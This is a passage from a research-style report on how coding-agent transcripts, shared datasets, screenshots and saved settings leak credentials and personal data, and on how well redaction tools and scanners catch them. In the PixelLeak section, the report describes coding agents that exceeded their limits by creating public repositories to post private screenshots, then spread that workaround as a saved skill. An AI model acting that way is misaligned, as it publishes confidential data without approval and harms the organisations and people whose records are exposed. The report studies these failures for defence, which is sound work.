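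Keeping the credential out of the session entirely is better still. Anthropic recommends rules that stop Claude Code from reading credential files. Codex has a filter that withholds environment variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names from the commands it runs, but a variable called `DATABASE_URL` would pass this filter even if its value contained a password. Either measure might not have stopped the clinic firm's agent from printing the connection string in the import job's settings.

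Deleting old session files is most useful after a software fix, because a fix like the one in Hermes applies only to new records. Deletion can't undo an earlier theft, and backups of the laptop may still contain the deleted files.

None of these measures removes the copies that a model provider already holds, and some agents also upload the saved session. GitHub syncs Copilot CLI sessions to the user's account by default, although on business plans an administrator must first allow it, according to GitHub's *Gain insights across your agent sessions with /chronicle* (2026). For Copilot in VS Code, Microsoft's *Query session history with chronicle* describes a filter that removes passwords, keys and connection strings before the upload, so the online copy may contain fewer secrets than the local one. Developers can also exclude chosen repositories in advance, according to Microsoft's *Sync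 Copilot sessions to GitHub*. But turning sync off does not delete sessions already online, according to Microsoft's *Save, sync, and query session history*, so developers who want to remove those have to delete them separately.

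## Agent sessions and screenshots published on the open web

Some developers publish their agents' sessions on purpose, to help researchers or to give open models better training data. Since April 2026 they have been able to upload session files straight to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's announcement, *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026), told users to upload the files from their local session folders "as-is". Those files can include any credential a command has printed. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, however, recommends reviewing and redacting traces before publishing them, and keeping them private if the owner isn't sure what they contain.

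Other material from agent sessions has reached outsiders because of a default setting, or because an agent published it without the developer noticing.

### The Cybersecurity AI dataset

The Spanish company Alias Robotics gives away CAI, an agent used for security testing. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes 230,935 sessions that the company collected from CAI's users between March 2025 and May 2026. The dataset is not on the open web, but Alias Robotics supplies portions of it to partner organisations and selected customers.

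A scan of the sessions found that in 1,059 of them, or 0.46%, the user had pasted at least one credential into a prompt. The scan first discarded strings that looked like placeholders, which had brought the number to 1,174. These were the main types:

| Type of credential | Different values | Sessions | Usernames |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON Web Tokens | 322 | 572 | 104 |
| OpenAI project keys | 232 | 256 | 112 |
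| Google API keys | 97 | 112 | 38 |
| Amazon cloud access keys | 34 | 37 | 8 |
| GitHub personal access tokens | 12 | 17 | 4 |

A JSON Web Token is a string that a web service issues to show that someone has logged in. Most of the tokens of this kind in the dataset came from web requests that users had copied whole. Users typically included the other keys by pasting in a settings file and telling the agent to continue from a failed run. One GitHub token appears 1,023 times across three sessions. A second group of 1,758 sessions, which partly overlaps with the first, contains the names of internal servers, storage buckets or customer subdomains.

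The scan covered only users' prompts, so the 0.46% doesn't count credentials that appear only in the agent's messages, tool calls or tool results, which CAI also logs. A scan of prompts alone would have missed 97% of the records with credential-like strings that Khan and Kumar K S found on one Intel employee's workstation. CAI's users may paste more than that employee did, but the share of CAI sessions with a credential somewhere in them is probably well above 0.46%.

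Mayoral-Vilches leaves redaction to the organisations that receive the data. The recommended procedure removes API keys, login tokens, email addresses and public IP addresses, and Alias Robotics drops the fields that attribute a session to a user before delivery. But recipients can reproduce the credential counts by running the same scanner on the portions they receive, which implies that the credentials are still there. The safety of each copy then depends on the recipient's procedures. Cursor took a similar risk when it gave Fireworks access to traces containing credentials. It would be safer for Alias Robotics to redact once, before delivery, and to use the scan results to warn the people whose keys it found.

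### What CAI's users agreed to

CAI sends its session logs to Alias Robotics by default, so anyone who installed the program and changed nothing contributed every session. The project's README discloses this and explains how to turn it off. Alias Robotics gives legitimate interest as its legal basis, a ground in EU data protection law that allows some uses of personal data without consent. The company presents the logs as what researchers contribute in return for free software.

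Mayoral-Vilches argues that users know their inputs are logged and paste credentials anyway because doing so makes the agent more useful. The data can't establish this, since they record what people pasted but not whether those people had read the README or remembered it months later. About 68,000 of the sessions ran under an administrator account or an unidentifiable username, typically in lab containers and automated systems, where there may have been no one to read a notice.

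Many of the sessions also involve other organisations' systems, since security testers work for clients. A tester who left the default on may have accepted the terms for their own prompts, but the client whose server names and login tokens appear in the log never installed CAI.

### Why deleting the original leaves other copies

Once data are public, other people build new datasets from them. In 2026, Truffle Security, which makes the secret scanner TruffleHog, scanned the public datasets on Hugging Face for credentials. Ayrey, in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, reports 221,303 different credentials in 6,003 datasets, all of which still worked when the company checked them with the services that had issued them. The scan covered about 815,000 dataset repositories and finished without errors on about 670,000 of them.

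These are AI training datasets of every kind, and most of the credentials came from public code and web pages. Ayrey gives no separate figure for agent transcripts. Many of the credentials give access to very little. The company found 8,594 working database logins, but many of the database names suggest tutorials and hobby projects, and the median MongoDB database held only 2.8 megabytes. One credential, however, gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data.

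Some of the leaks began in conversations with AI. Someone pasted a key for Infura, a blockchain service, into ChatGPT. WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, captured the conversation, and other datasets copied from WildChat. Truffle Security found the key in 1,131 datasets, at 10,162 places in their files. If WildChat's maintainers removed the key, the other 1,130 datasets would still contain it. The people who run those datasets might never learn of the removal, and anyone who had already downloaded a copy would still have the key. Of all the credentials found in the scan, 44% appeared in more than one dataset.

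The owner of a leaked key can still revoke it, but often doesn't know about the leak. Hugging Face scans each public upload with TruffleHog and emails the uploader if it finds a working secret. But every working cloud or database credential that Truffle Security could trace belonged to someone other than the dataset's publisher. In that case, the uploader can delete the file but can't revoke the key, and may have no way to find its owner. Truffle Security had the same difficulty finding 221,303 owners, so it is asking the services that issued the keys to revoke them in bulk.

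Public agent sessions also spread from one dataset to another. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that simulates users of coding agents, draws on two collections, SWE-chat and SWE-Together. SWE-Together takes some of its sessions from SWE-chat and distributes them under a different licence. A developer who wanted to withdraw a session would have to trace it through both collections and any projects built on them.

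### PixelLeak

In September 2026 the security company Glow reported that coding agents had been publishing screenshots of organisations' unreleased work. Glow's *PixelLeak* counts more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public repositories on GitHub, from developers at more than 300 organisations. The agents published the images without any outsider breaking in, and each case Glow investigated began with a developer asking an agent to show that a visual change had worked.

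Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues review before it becomes part of the project. People can attach images to a pull request on GitHub's website, but coding agents generally use GitHub's command-line program. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains that this program could add text but not pictures. Some agents got around this by creating a new public repository, uploading the screenshots there and linking to them from the private pull request. Reviewers saw the pictures in the expected place and had little reason to ask where they were stored.

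Glow reproduced this with Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 5 model on a private copy of the game Minesweeper. According to its recorded reasoning, the agent concluded that it had to host the screenshots elsewhere because GitHub couldn't display images from a private repository in a pull request and the project was supposed to contain only one file. It could instead have left the screenshots in a local folder and asked the developer to attach them, which would have taken the developer a minute without exposing them.

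Company security checks missed most of these images because firms normally monitor the repositories in their own GitHub organisation, and in 93% of cases the images were in a repository under an employee's personal username. At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent put screenshots of a utility company's billing records in a developer's personal account, and they were still online when Glow got in touch. Glow advises firms to start from a list of everyone who has contributed to their private code, including people who have since left. A firm can't delete files from a former employee's account, so it may have to ask that person or GitHub to do it.

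Secret scanners would have been little help even in the right accounts, because they search text for strings that look like credentials, and a screenshot stores a visible password as pixels rather than characters. Software can extract text from images before scanning it, but a customer's bill or the design of an unreleased feature has no standard form for a rule to match.

Agents also repeated the workaround. Within a week, more than a dozen agents at one software company had saved it as a skill, a set of reusable instructions, and they went on to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings. In about a third of the affected organisations, developers were running gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code review. Pipeline Mag's *PixelLeak* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that GitHub's command-line program can now attach images, but that saved skills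 may still contain the old method. Firms therefore need to search those skills as well as update the program.

All the counts come from Glow, which sells security software. They are hard to check because Glow did not name the organisations. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Glow's advice that security teams configure agents not to work unattended. A narrower rule requiring a person's approval before an agent creates anything public would have caught the Minesweeper case and interrupted developers much less often.

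### Commands saved with their passwords

Approval prompts can lead to a leak. When Claude Code asks permission to run a command and the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the command in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a settings file inside the project folder. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) explains that it saves the command character for character, including any password. If the developer at the clinic software firm had approved the agent's database command this way, the connection string would have been stored in a sixth place. The 30-day limit on transcripts doesn't apply to this file because it holds settings, not a session record. If the developer uploads the whole project folder to a public repository, the password is published too.

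The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for this file in early November 2026. According to Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 011*, it found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 (1.1%) contained what it judged to be a real secret. Those files held 1,379 different secrets. Apiiro's widely reported total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories includes another 1,160 found elsewhere. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) lists these other sources as the repositories' past versions, shared settings files and agent transcripts stored with the code. The reports don't give a separate count for the transcripts.

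Apiiro looked for strings that matched a known provider's key format and for passwords next to a public server address, then counted those that an AI reviewer judged to be real. It did not try to use any of the secrets, but one organisation it notified confirmed that its key still worked. An earlier scan of packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, did check for working credentials. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of roughly 46,500 packages contained the settings file and that 33 of those files held live credentials. That is one file in 13, a much higher rate than on GitHub, though the two scans covered different material and used different tests.

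The risk grows as approvals accumulate. KIberblick reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. Of the 16 coding agents that Apiiro examined, only Claude Code saved the full command by default. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of Claude Code said the company is considering removing secrets from the saved rules. That would protect new files, but the old ones would remain in a repository's history, so developers would still have to change any password they had already uploaded.

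### What consent to publish would require

A person can agree to have a session logged without agreeing to publish it. Baumann and colleagues say that the developers in SWE-chat opted in by installing the logging tool Entire. The researchers' software continually finds new sessions in public repositories and adds them to the dataset. The developers chose the tool and made their repositories public, but neither choice shows that they expected to become research subjects, much less that they agreed to later uses. *SWE-WhatIf* uses recorded sessions to build programs that imitate how a particular user directs an agent, and it warns that others could use them to impersonate the real person without that person's knowledge.

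*SWE-WhatIf* asked for much more specific agreement in its own user study. Participants gave informed consent before handing over their sessions, knowing that model providers would receive the sessions. The researchers replaced credentials and identifying details on the participants' computers and uploaded only the parts they needed. An ethics board at KAIST, a South Korean university, approved the study.

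Two donation projects redact sessions on the donor's own machine. Trace Commons' *An open commons for code agent traces* describes a command that cleans a session, shows the user what it removed and sends the rest only after the user confirms. *Transcript Donation Lab* redacts sessions in the browser and can replace all code with placeholders. It also warns donors that removing a session later may not retract copies that others have made. Donors need to know this before they agree, because they may not be able to withdraw their consent effectively afterwards.

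Reviewing a session properly takes time. SWE-chat has 11.6 million logged events, an average of about 640 per session. At that rate, the two or three sessions that *Transcript Donation Lab* suggests as a first donation could mean checking well over a thousand entries, although many are routine progress messages. A donor who reads only a summary of what the filter removed won't see any sensitive material it missed.

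Reviewing a session carefully doesn't give the donor the right to publish other people's material. An employee usually can't license an employer's code to the public, so publication needs the employer's permission. Trace Commons avoids this problem by accepting only sessions on public, openly licensed projects. The rule is sensible, but a session on a public project may still include private files that the agent read elsewhere on the computer.

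A developer also cannot consent for the people whose records the agent retrieved. Before publishing the session from the clinic software firm, the developer would need the firm's permission to release the import script and would have to remove the database password and the patients' rows. Removing only the names might not be enough, because the reasons for the visits might identify some patients. Asking the ten patients for consent would be impractical and would mean contacting them about medical appointments for a purpose they never had in mind. The developer could instead repeat the repair on a test database with invented patients and publish that session, which would show the same date error and fix.

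## What pattern-based redaction misses

The donation projects and the SWE-chat researchers rely on software to find and remove sensitive text in sessions. For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues ran Microsoft's Presidio over every user prompt and agent reply to find names, email addresses and phone numbers, and TruffleHog to find credentials. A filter limited to prompts and replies doesn't redact anything the agent's tools returned.

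Most of this software relies on pattern-based redaction, which uses fixed rules to find sensitive text by its form and then delete or replace it. The method is fast and catches many secrets, but it misses any whose form or surroundings were not foreseen by whoever wrote the rules.

### How scanners recognise a secret

Many services issue keys with a distinctive form. For example, an Amazon cloud access key begins with `AKIA`, and a key for the email service SendGrid begins with `SG.` and has a fixed length. A scanner stores each form as a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings, and reports any text that matches. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) examines three scanners, one of which has 43 rules of this general kind.

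Some keys have no distinctive form, so scanners detect them by the name beside them. Twelve of those 43 rules match a value only if a keyword such as `aws_secret` appears next to it. They can catch a key in a settings file but miss the same key printed alone on a line.

A scanner can also measure how random a string looks by calculating its entropy in bits per character, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the string that consists of character i. A string of one repeated character scores 0, and a string of 16 different characters scores 4. A 12-character password can't score more than about 3.6, so a scanner with a threshold of 4 would never report it. A much lower threshold would flag ordinary words such as "appointments", which scores 3.1.

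People's names don't have a recognisable form the way phone numbers and email addresses do. To find names, Presidio uses named-entity recognition, in which a language-processing model predicts from the surrounding words whether a word refers to a person.

### One key in a process listing

In *SlotGuard*'s example of an access key in a process listing, the entry has this form, with `THE_KEY` in place of the real value:

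`AZURE_OPENAI_KEY="${AZURE_OPENAI_KEY:-THE_KEY}" uv run python experiment.py`

In a command shell, `${NAME:-value}` expands to the content of `NAME`, or to the text after `:-` if `NAME` is empty or unset. Somebody had typed the real key after the `:-` as a fallback.

Suppose an API key is a run of 32 letters and digits with no prefix, inside a quoted value that begins with a dollar sign and a brace. A format rule has nothing distinctive to match, and a rule for any 32 such characters would also match many harmless checksums. A rule based on variable names finds `AZURE_OPENAI_KEY=`, but fails if it requires the key to start right after the quotation mark. The entropy check in the 43-rule scanner also misses the key, because it considers only unbroken runs of letters, digits and a few symbols between quotation marks, and the dollar sign and braces break the run. A name recogniser misses it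 too, because it looks only for people's names.

A key in a well-known format might also have gone undetected. Mishra generated credentials from the scanners' own formulas and put them in twelve contexts, including settings files, web addresses and function calls. When the key was an argument in a function call, Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, missed six of the nine types it normally detects. The rules for those six types accept only certain characters after the key, such as quotation marks, spaces and semicolons, so they fail when the next character is a closing bracket, comma, ampersand or closing brace. A closing brace always follows the key in a shell fallback, so the version of Gitleaks that Mishra tested would presumably have missed an Amazon or Google key in the same line.

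Five rules in Mishra's 43-rule scanner could fail on keys that end in a hyphen. SendGrid keys can end in any of 64 characters, so the scanner would miss about one in 64 of them. TruffleHog handled punctuation correctly, but it recognised only six of the ten credential types when each appeared alone. It found Amazon access keys only when the matching secret key was nearby.

Agents' transcripts probably contain more of these awkward cases than source code does, because so much of their text is program output. Chen (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, analysed 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and found 1,708 security issues in 520 of them. Debug messages, which programmers can write in any form, accounted for 73.5% of the issues.

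Tests on real credentials are rare because researchers can't publish the data. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on 194 credentials exposed by live web applications. The scanner with the best overall score, SecretSifter, found 77.8% of them, while another raised 1,402 false alarms. SecretSifter's result may overstate its performance. A separate paper on the tool, *SecretSifter* (2026), acknowledges that its author knew which types of credential the organisation used when developing several of the detection rules.

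### The SlotGuard experiment

Xia and Park designed SlotGuard to hide sensitive text from the model provider while letting the agent keep working. It runs on the developer's machine and rewrites each prompt before it is sent. In an experiment published in July 2026, they generated 200 artificial sessions and planted 852 credentials in them. Some were in plain view, while others were inside longer strings, altered, repeated in a later turn, or split into pieces that a reader could put back together.

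| Method | Credentials leaked | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| Typed placeholders | 23.5% | 100% |
| Realistic substitutes alone | 23.5% | 100% |
| Full SlotGuard | 0% | 0% |

A typed placeholder is a label such as `API_KEY` with a code attached, so the model can tell hidden values apart. Xia and Park took their placeholder rules from VibeGuard, an open-source redaction tool.

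The 23.5% is 200 of the 852 credentials, which matches the number of split credentials, all of which leaked under both partial methods. Since all 200 sessions leaked, each must have contained exactly one split credential. The session figure therefore depends heavily on how Xia and Park distributed these credentials. If they had put them all into ten sessions, the same rules would have missed just as many credentials, but only ten sessions would have leaked.

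SlotGuard replaces a credential with a random fake in the same general format, such as the same prefix, length and set of characters, so commands containing it are still valid and the model doesn't treat the key as missing. It keeps the useful parts of file paths, so `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. *SurrogateShield* (2026) applies a similar idea to personal details in prompts and adds an average of about 26 milliseconds per query.

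SlotGuard also keeps a memory of the session. A table records each real value with its stand-in, and links connect the value to fragments, altered forms and later mentions. Adding this memory stopped the leak of the 200 split credentials. The links depend on keywords and patterns, so a paraphrase could still get through.

The third technique is local restoration. When the model requests a command that contains a fake key, SlotGuard inserts the real one just before the command runs and keeps it out of the text sent to the provider. It restores only values in its own table. It rejected all 64 requests that the researchers forged to misuse this step, but in a separate set of 24 difficult inputs it let one through, `/root/.ssh/id_rsa`, which is a common location for a private login key.

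The researchers then measured how much each method interfered with the agent's work, using 200 tasks and four models:

| Model | No protection | Generic labels | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Generic redaction replaces every path with a word such as `PATH`, so an agent can't tell which file to open. A developer whose agent fails 39 of 40 tasks will soon turn the filter off. A second test with 160 items gave a similar ranking, though it checked only whether the model chose the right file.

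SlotGuard's rules were much worse at detecting sensitive text by its meaning than by its format. In a test with 30 filenames, the rules found 40% of the sensitive ones and raised no false alarms. Adding a small model running on the same computer raised this to 100%, but the reported scores imply that about one in six of the flagged names was harmless. The model also took 742 milliseconds per pass, whereas the rules rewrote a whole turn in about 0.014 milliseconds. Xia and Park therefore made the model optional.

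These results come from artificial text, and the people who planted the credentials also wrote the defence. Xia and Park did not compare SlotGuard with production secret scanners or commercial data-protection products, and nobody seriously tried to reconstruct the hidden values from the remaining text. The test found no leaks among 852 credentials, which is statistically compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 0.35%, and that limit applies only to credentials like the planted ones.

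Realistic fakes can also trigger false alarms when stored transcripts are scanned later, because a scanner can't tell a fake key from a live one by its form. The table that links the fakes to the real values is a list of the session's secrets, so someone has to protect or delete it.

### A perfect score on an empty test

Recall is the share of sensitive items that a detector finds. A recall of 100% means little unless the test included items the detector could have missed.

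NovaFabric is an open-source program that records agents' runs as evidence for auditors and removes secrets from the record. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) withdrew a recall figure of 100% from an earlier draft. The figure came from two test scenarios that, on review, contained no planted secrets, so the scanner had nothing to find.

Another scenario did contain a planted secret, and the scanner missed it in all ten runs. That result also doesn't show how well the scanner normally works, because the secret was an invented string that matched none of the scanner's 14 key formats.

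In a new test, Seyedkazemi Ardebili planted one credential for each of the 14 formats in ten artificial records, along with nine harmless strings. Every time, the scanner removed all 14 credentials, but it also removed three of the harmless strings: a code identifying a software version, a file checksum and a run identifier. An investigator may need those strings to establish which code the agent changed.

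Stricter rules fixed the false alarms but miss some real keys. Older keys for Pinecone, a database service, have exactly the same form as run identifiers, so no pattern can separate them. Seyedkazemi Ardebili chose to keep the identifiers, which meant leaving the old keys unredacted too. That may be the right choice for a record meant as evidence, but a company that still uses old Pinecone keys would want both redacted.

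The repaired test shows that the scanner removes what its rules describe. It doesn't show how much of a real agent's output those rules cover. In a technical report the following month, Seyedkazemi Ardebili listed what they don't cover:

- private keys in PEM format, a common text format for cryptographic keys
- JSON Web Tokens and bearer tokens, which grant access to whoever presents them
- passwords
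- connection strings
- several cloud companies' key formats
- personal data in general, for which NovaFabric has a separate optional filter

By this list, the standard scanner would have left both the clinic software firm's connection string and its patients' names in place.

NovaFabric signs a record of each redaction, so an auditor can check that nobody has altered the record. But the signature can't show that the scanner found everything. Newer versions scan the redacted output again, which helps if a removal failed, but a second pass with the same rules still won't find a connection string if no rule describes one.

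### From recall to leaking sessions

If a scanner finds each secret in a session with probability r, independently of the others, it finds all n secrets with probability rⁿ. At 99% recall and 20 secrets, that probability is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so roughly 1,800 of 10,000 sessions would still contain at least one secret. Reducing that number to 100 would require a recall of about 99.95%, or one miss in 2,000 secrets. At 77.8% recall, the best result in the web application test, more than half of sessions with three secrets would still contain at least one.

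Misses cluster by credential type. Mishra measured recall for each of ten credential types, with three scanners and two sets of test data, and all 60 results were exactly 0 or 1. A scanner caught every example of a type or none, depending on whether it had a rule that worked for that type in that setting, so testing 40 examples of one type gave no more information than testing one.

The number of sessions that leak therefore depends on where the missed types of secret occur. Ten thousand sessions with 20 secrets each contain 200,000 secrets, and a scanner with 99% recall misses 2,000 of them. If each missed secret is in a different session, 2,000 sessions leak, but only 100 leak if the missed secrets all belong to one project whose sessions contain no other secrets. In that case, each leaking session exposes all 20 of its secrets.

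The SlotGuard test was close to the first of these extremes. Its sessions held an average of 4.26 credentials, and typed placeholders caught 76.5% of them. If the misses had been independent, about a third of the sessions would have had no credentials left after redaction, but every session had at least one.

A scanner's good average recall can be misleading for a single company, because the same credential may recur across many sessions. The clinic software firm uses the same connection string every time its import job runs. If the scanner has no rule for that string, every session that touches the job leaks the password in it, even if the scanner removes hundreds of short-lived tokens from the same transcripts. A firm should list the kinds of credential it uses, plant dummy versions in realistic tool output, and report recall for each kind. The test should also include commit hashes, checksums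 and identifiers that the scanner should leave alone.

### Using models to find what rules miss

Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, tested redaction on 100 artificial CVs, each containing the applicant's details and the name and phone number of one reference. Fixed rules and a search for the applicant's name, which the system already knew, caught 800 of the 900 personal details, missing only the references' names. With a name recogniser added, the filter caught all 900. The fastest version with a recogniser took about 13 milliseconds per CV, compared with about nine seconds for the language model that would process the CV.

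The test was easy because the CVs shared one layout and used only five names for the references. The recogniser still mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person's name until the researchers added a list of exceptions. A software firm would need its own list, because many programs, such as Jenkins, have names that look like people's names.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that labels names, addresses, account numbers and secrets in text. It can run on the user's own computer, and developers can adjust how readily it flags a string. OpenAI reports 98% recall on a public benchmark but warns that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and that its performance may vary on unfamiliar kinds of text. If misses were independent, a model with 98% recall would catch every sensitive item in only about 36% of texts that contain 50 of them.

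California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from police reports with names and references to race removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested their own redaction program, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on real police reports. They counted a narrative as a failure if the program missed even one item. The program failed on 3.3% of narratives, but it did better than leading open-source tools, including the one OpenAI had released in April. The researchers had already used errors found during testing to cut the program's failure rate by nearly 80%.

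Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in only 0.7% of the reports they processed in 2025. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the documents and program versions differed, but the lower rate may also reflect busy readers failing to notice or report what a filter missed. A company shouldn't take a lack of complaints as evidence that its redaction works.

Large models have drawbacks besides the extra time. If another company hosts the model, that company receives the unredacted transcript. A model that rewrites text can also change words it should have left alone. Walia and colleagues' program rejects a result if unintended changes exceed about a tenth of the characters, which catches gross errors but could miss a small one. For a transcript that may serve as evidence, it is safer to have the model mark what to remove and have ordinary software delete it.

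Another approach is to discard doubtful sessions whole. *TrajLong* did this after using a language model to judge whether each task involved sensitive personal information or a confidential company project. This avoids the need to find each sensitive phrase, but it leaves less of the office work that the model being trained is supposed to learn. A company investigating a failure also can't use this approach, because it needs the session to understand what happened.

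### When to redact

Redacting a prompt before it leaves the developer's machine protects the most copies. Yashwant and colleagues point out that the provider, the application's logs and the monitoring service all receive the cleaned text. But the filter has to work within milliseconds, and a mistake can stop the agent from finishing its task. A filter built into the harness can identify which text came from a tool and restore real values when a command runs. Xia and Park note that a filter on the network receives only the finished request, so it works better as a last check.

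NovaFabric redacts later, when it finishes recording a run. This protects the stored record but not the provider's copy.

At this first stage, a company can also search for the exact secrets it already knows, much as Yashwant and colleagues searched for the applicant's name. A filter connected to the clinic software firm's password store could find the database password inside the connection string, whatever punctuation surrounded it. The filter would miss encoded or split copies, and it would need strong protection because it can read the passwords. For a firm with a limited number of important credentials, this would probably help more than adding another hundred format rules.

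A second check before sharing can be slower and more thorough, and might have caught the working credentials in Cursor's traces. The company has time to run a larger model on its own machines, have someone read a sample, and inspect screenshots. It also knows who will receive the data and why. An outside engineer debugging a file error may need the folder structure, while someone counting how often agents fail doesn't need any of the text. Even after a careful check, the remaining details may identify someone.

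Scanning old transcripts in storage is still useful, because rules improve and companies learn about new key formats. When a late scan finds a credential that still works, the company should rotate it before editing the transcript, since someone may already have copied the file. Excessive redaction is harder to correct. If an early rule deleted the code that identifies a software version, a better rule can't restore it. A company can guard against this by keeping the original in a separate encrypted store for a few weeks, with very few readers and a fixed deletion date, while engineers work from the redacted copy.

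## What remains after names and credentials are removed

A transcript with every name and password removed still describes somebody's work. The description may identify that person if the work is unusual, and it may let a competitor copy the methods if they are valuable. Researchers tested both risks in 2026.

### Re-identifying Anthropic's interview participants

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI. The company had redacted some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) studied the 125 interviews with scientists, whom the interviewer had asked to describe a recent research project. A model judged that 24 of these interviews mentioned published work, and Li had a language model with web search look for the publications. It found the right one for six interviews. Each attempt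 took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the six publications were theses or dissertations, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while a jointly written paper only narrows the choice to its authors.

The model had given seven matches a very high confidence rating. Li checked each one by comparing details such as methods, results, timelines and team members in the transcript and the publication, and rejected one because the project seemed to still be under review. Li had no list of participants to confirm the other six.

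Two later studies tried to identify people from the same interviews. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) covered 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) covered all 1,250 participants.

| Study | Transcripts tried | Matches accepted | How the researchers checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 | 6 | Compared transcript and publication by hand |
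| Lermen and colleagues | 33 | 9 | Judged by hand, rejecting two others |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 | 43 | Required the same person in at least three of four runs |

The last check is less reliable than it seems, because a model can name the same wrong person several times. None of the studies can count the people the models missed.

Li told Anthropic about the problem the day after the release and suggested hiding the dataset and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company then changed the dataset's description to clarify that the consent covered raw transcripts, but by 8 January 2026 it had done nothing further.

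That consent counts strongly in Anthropic's favour. But the interviewer had told the general workforce group that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you", which many people would take as a promise of anonymity. The scientists may not have realised that describing a project could identify them. Some had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow.

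Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names, so that they could check the models' identifications against known answers. They took 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified and masked the names with Presidio, the tool the SWE-chat researchers used. The average success rate across 12 model configurations fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and 85.3% of the people were still identified by at least one model. Masking changed 0.42% of the characters and left clues in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a period of years.

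These rates would be much lower for the general population, because everyone in the test had a public profile. They also varied widely by occupation. On average, a model confidently identified 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li had more success when they trained a small model to find identifying phrases, then redacted them. This lowered average accuracy to 35.1% while changing 2.64% of the text.

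Telling the models not to identify anyone lowered accuracy further, to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model named nobody, the person's name had appeared in its search results. So an agent that follows such an instruction can still produce a new transcript with the name in it.

### Why agent sessions differ from interviews

An agent's session contains exact pieces of the work, such as function names, error messages and folder layouts, whereas an interviewee describes work from memory. If the project is or becomes public, these details may match published code that carries its contributors' names. One session may reveal little about a developer, but a year of them can show working hours, preferred tools and a series of projects that few other people share.

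Other features of coding sessions make identification harder. Wen and Li found that the models' searches often drew on the first exchange of an interview, where people explained their background and expertise. Coding sessions rarely open that way. The developer at the clinic software firm typed only "The nightly import stopped. Find out why." Much of the rest of a session is routine program output that looks the same for thousands of developers. Search engines don't index private code. Several people usually work on it, so a stranger who recognises the product may identify only the employer.

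Users in sessions on research or open-source software are therefore probably at least as easy to identify as the scientists in the interviews. A stranger would find it much harder to identify the user in a session on private business software, but a colleague who knows who maintains the import job could do it immediately. The interview results don't provide a re-identification rate for either kind of session. They also cover only the person speaking, while a session can identify people whose records the agent retrieved, such as the firm's patients.

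### Working methods in agents' traces

Companies increasingly write their methods down as skills for agents to follow. A skill might contain a formula for screening drugs or the threshold at which a valuation needs a second check. When an agent uses the skill, those details enter its trace. Xu, He and Fung (2026), in *REDACT*, define three policies for releasing such a trace:

- **Raw:** the company releases most of the run, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results.
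- **Answer only:** it releases just the final output.
- **Protected trace:** it keeps the output, the evidence of which tools the agent used and the order of the steps, but replaces formulas, thresholds, specialised tool choices and checks with general descriptions.

To make a protected trace, one model reads the skill and lists the details worth protecting, a person removes duplicates from the list, and a model rewrites the trace accordingly. This works only for methods the company has written down, because undocumented know-how won't be on the list, even if engineers typed it into the session.

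Xu and colleagues tested the method on 75 specialised tasks. One agent carried out each task with the relevant skill, and other agents then attempted the same task with only the released traces. Automatic checks scored how many of the required steps they completed. The agents averaged 68.0% without any help and 76.5% with the original skill, a gain of 8.5 points. The share of know-how transferred is the gain from the traces divided by those 8.5 points.

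| How agents used the traces | Score with raw traces | Know-how transferred | Score with protected traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent wrote a new skill from them | 73.5% | 65% | 67.5% |
| Several agents wrote and refined a skill | 73.7% | 67% | 66.3% |
| Agents used similar traces as examples | 71.8% | 45% | 65.5% |

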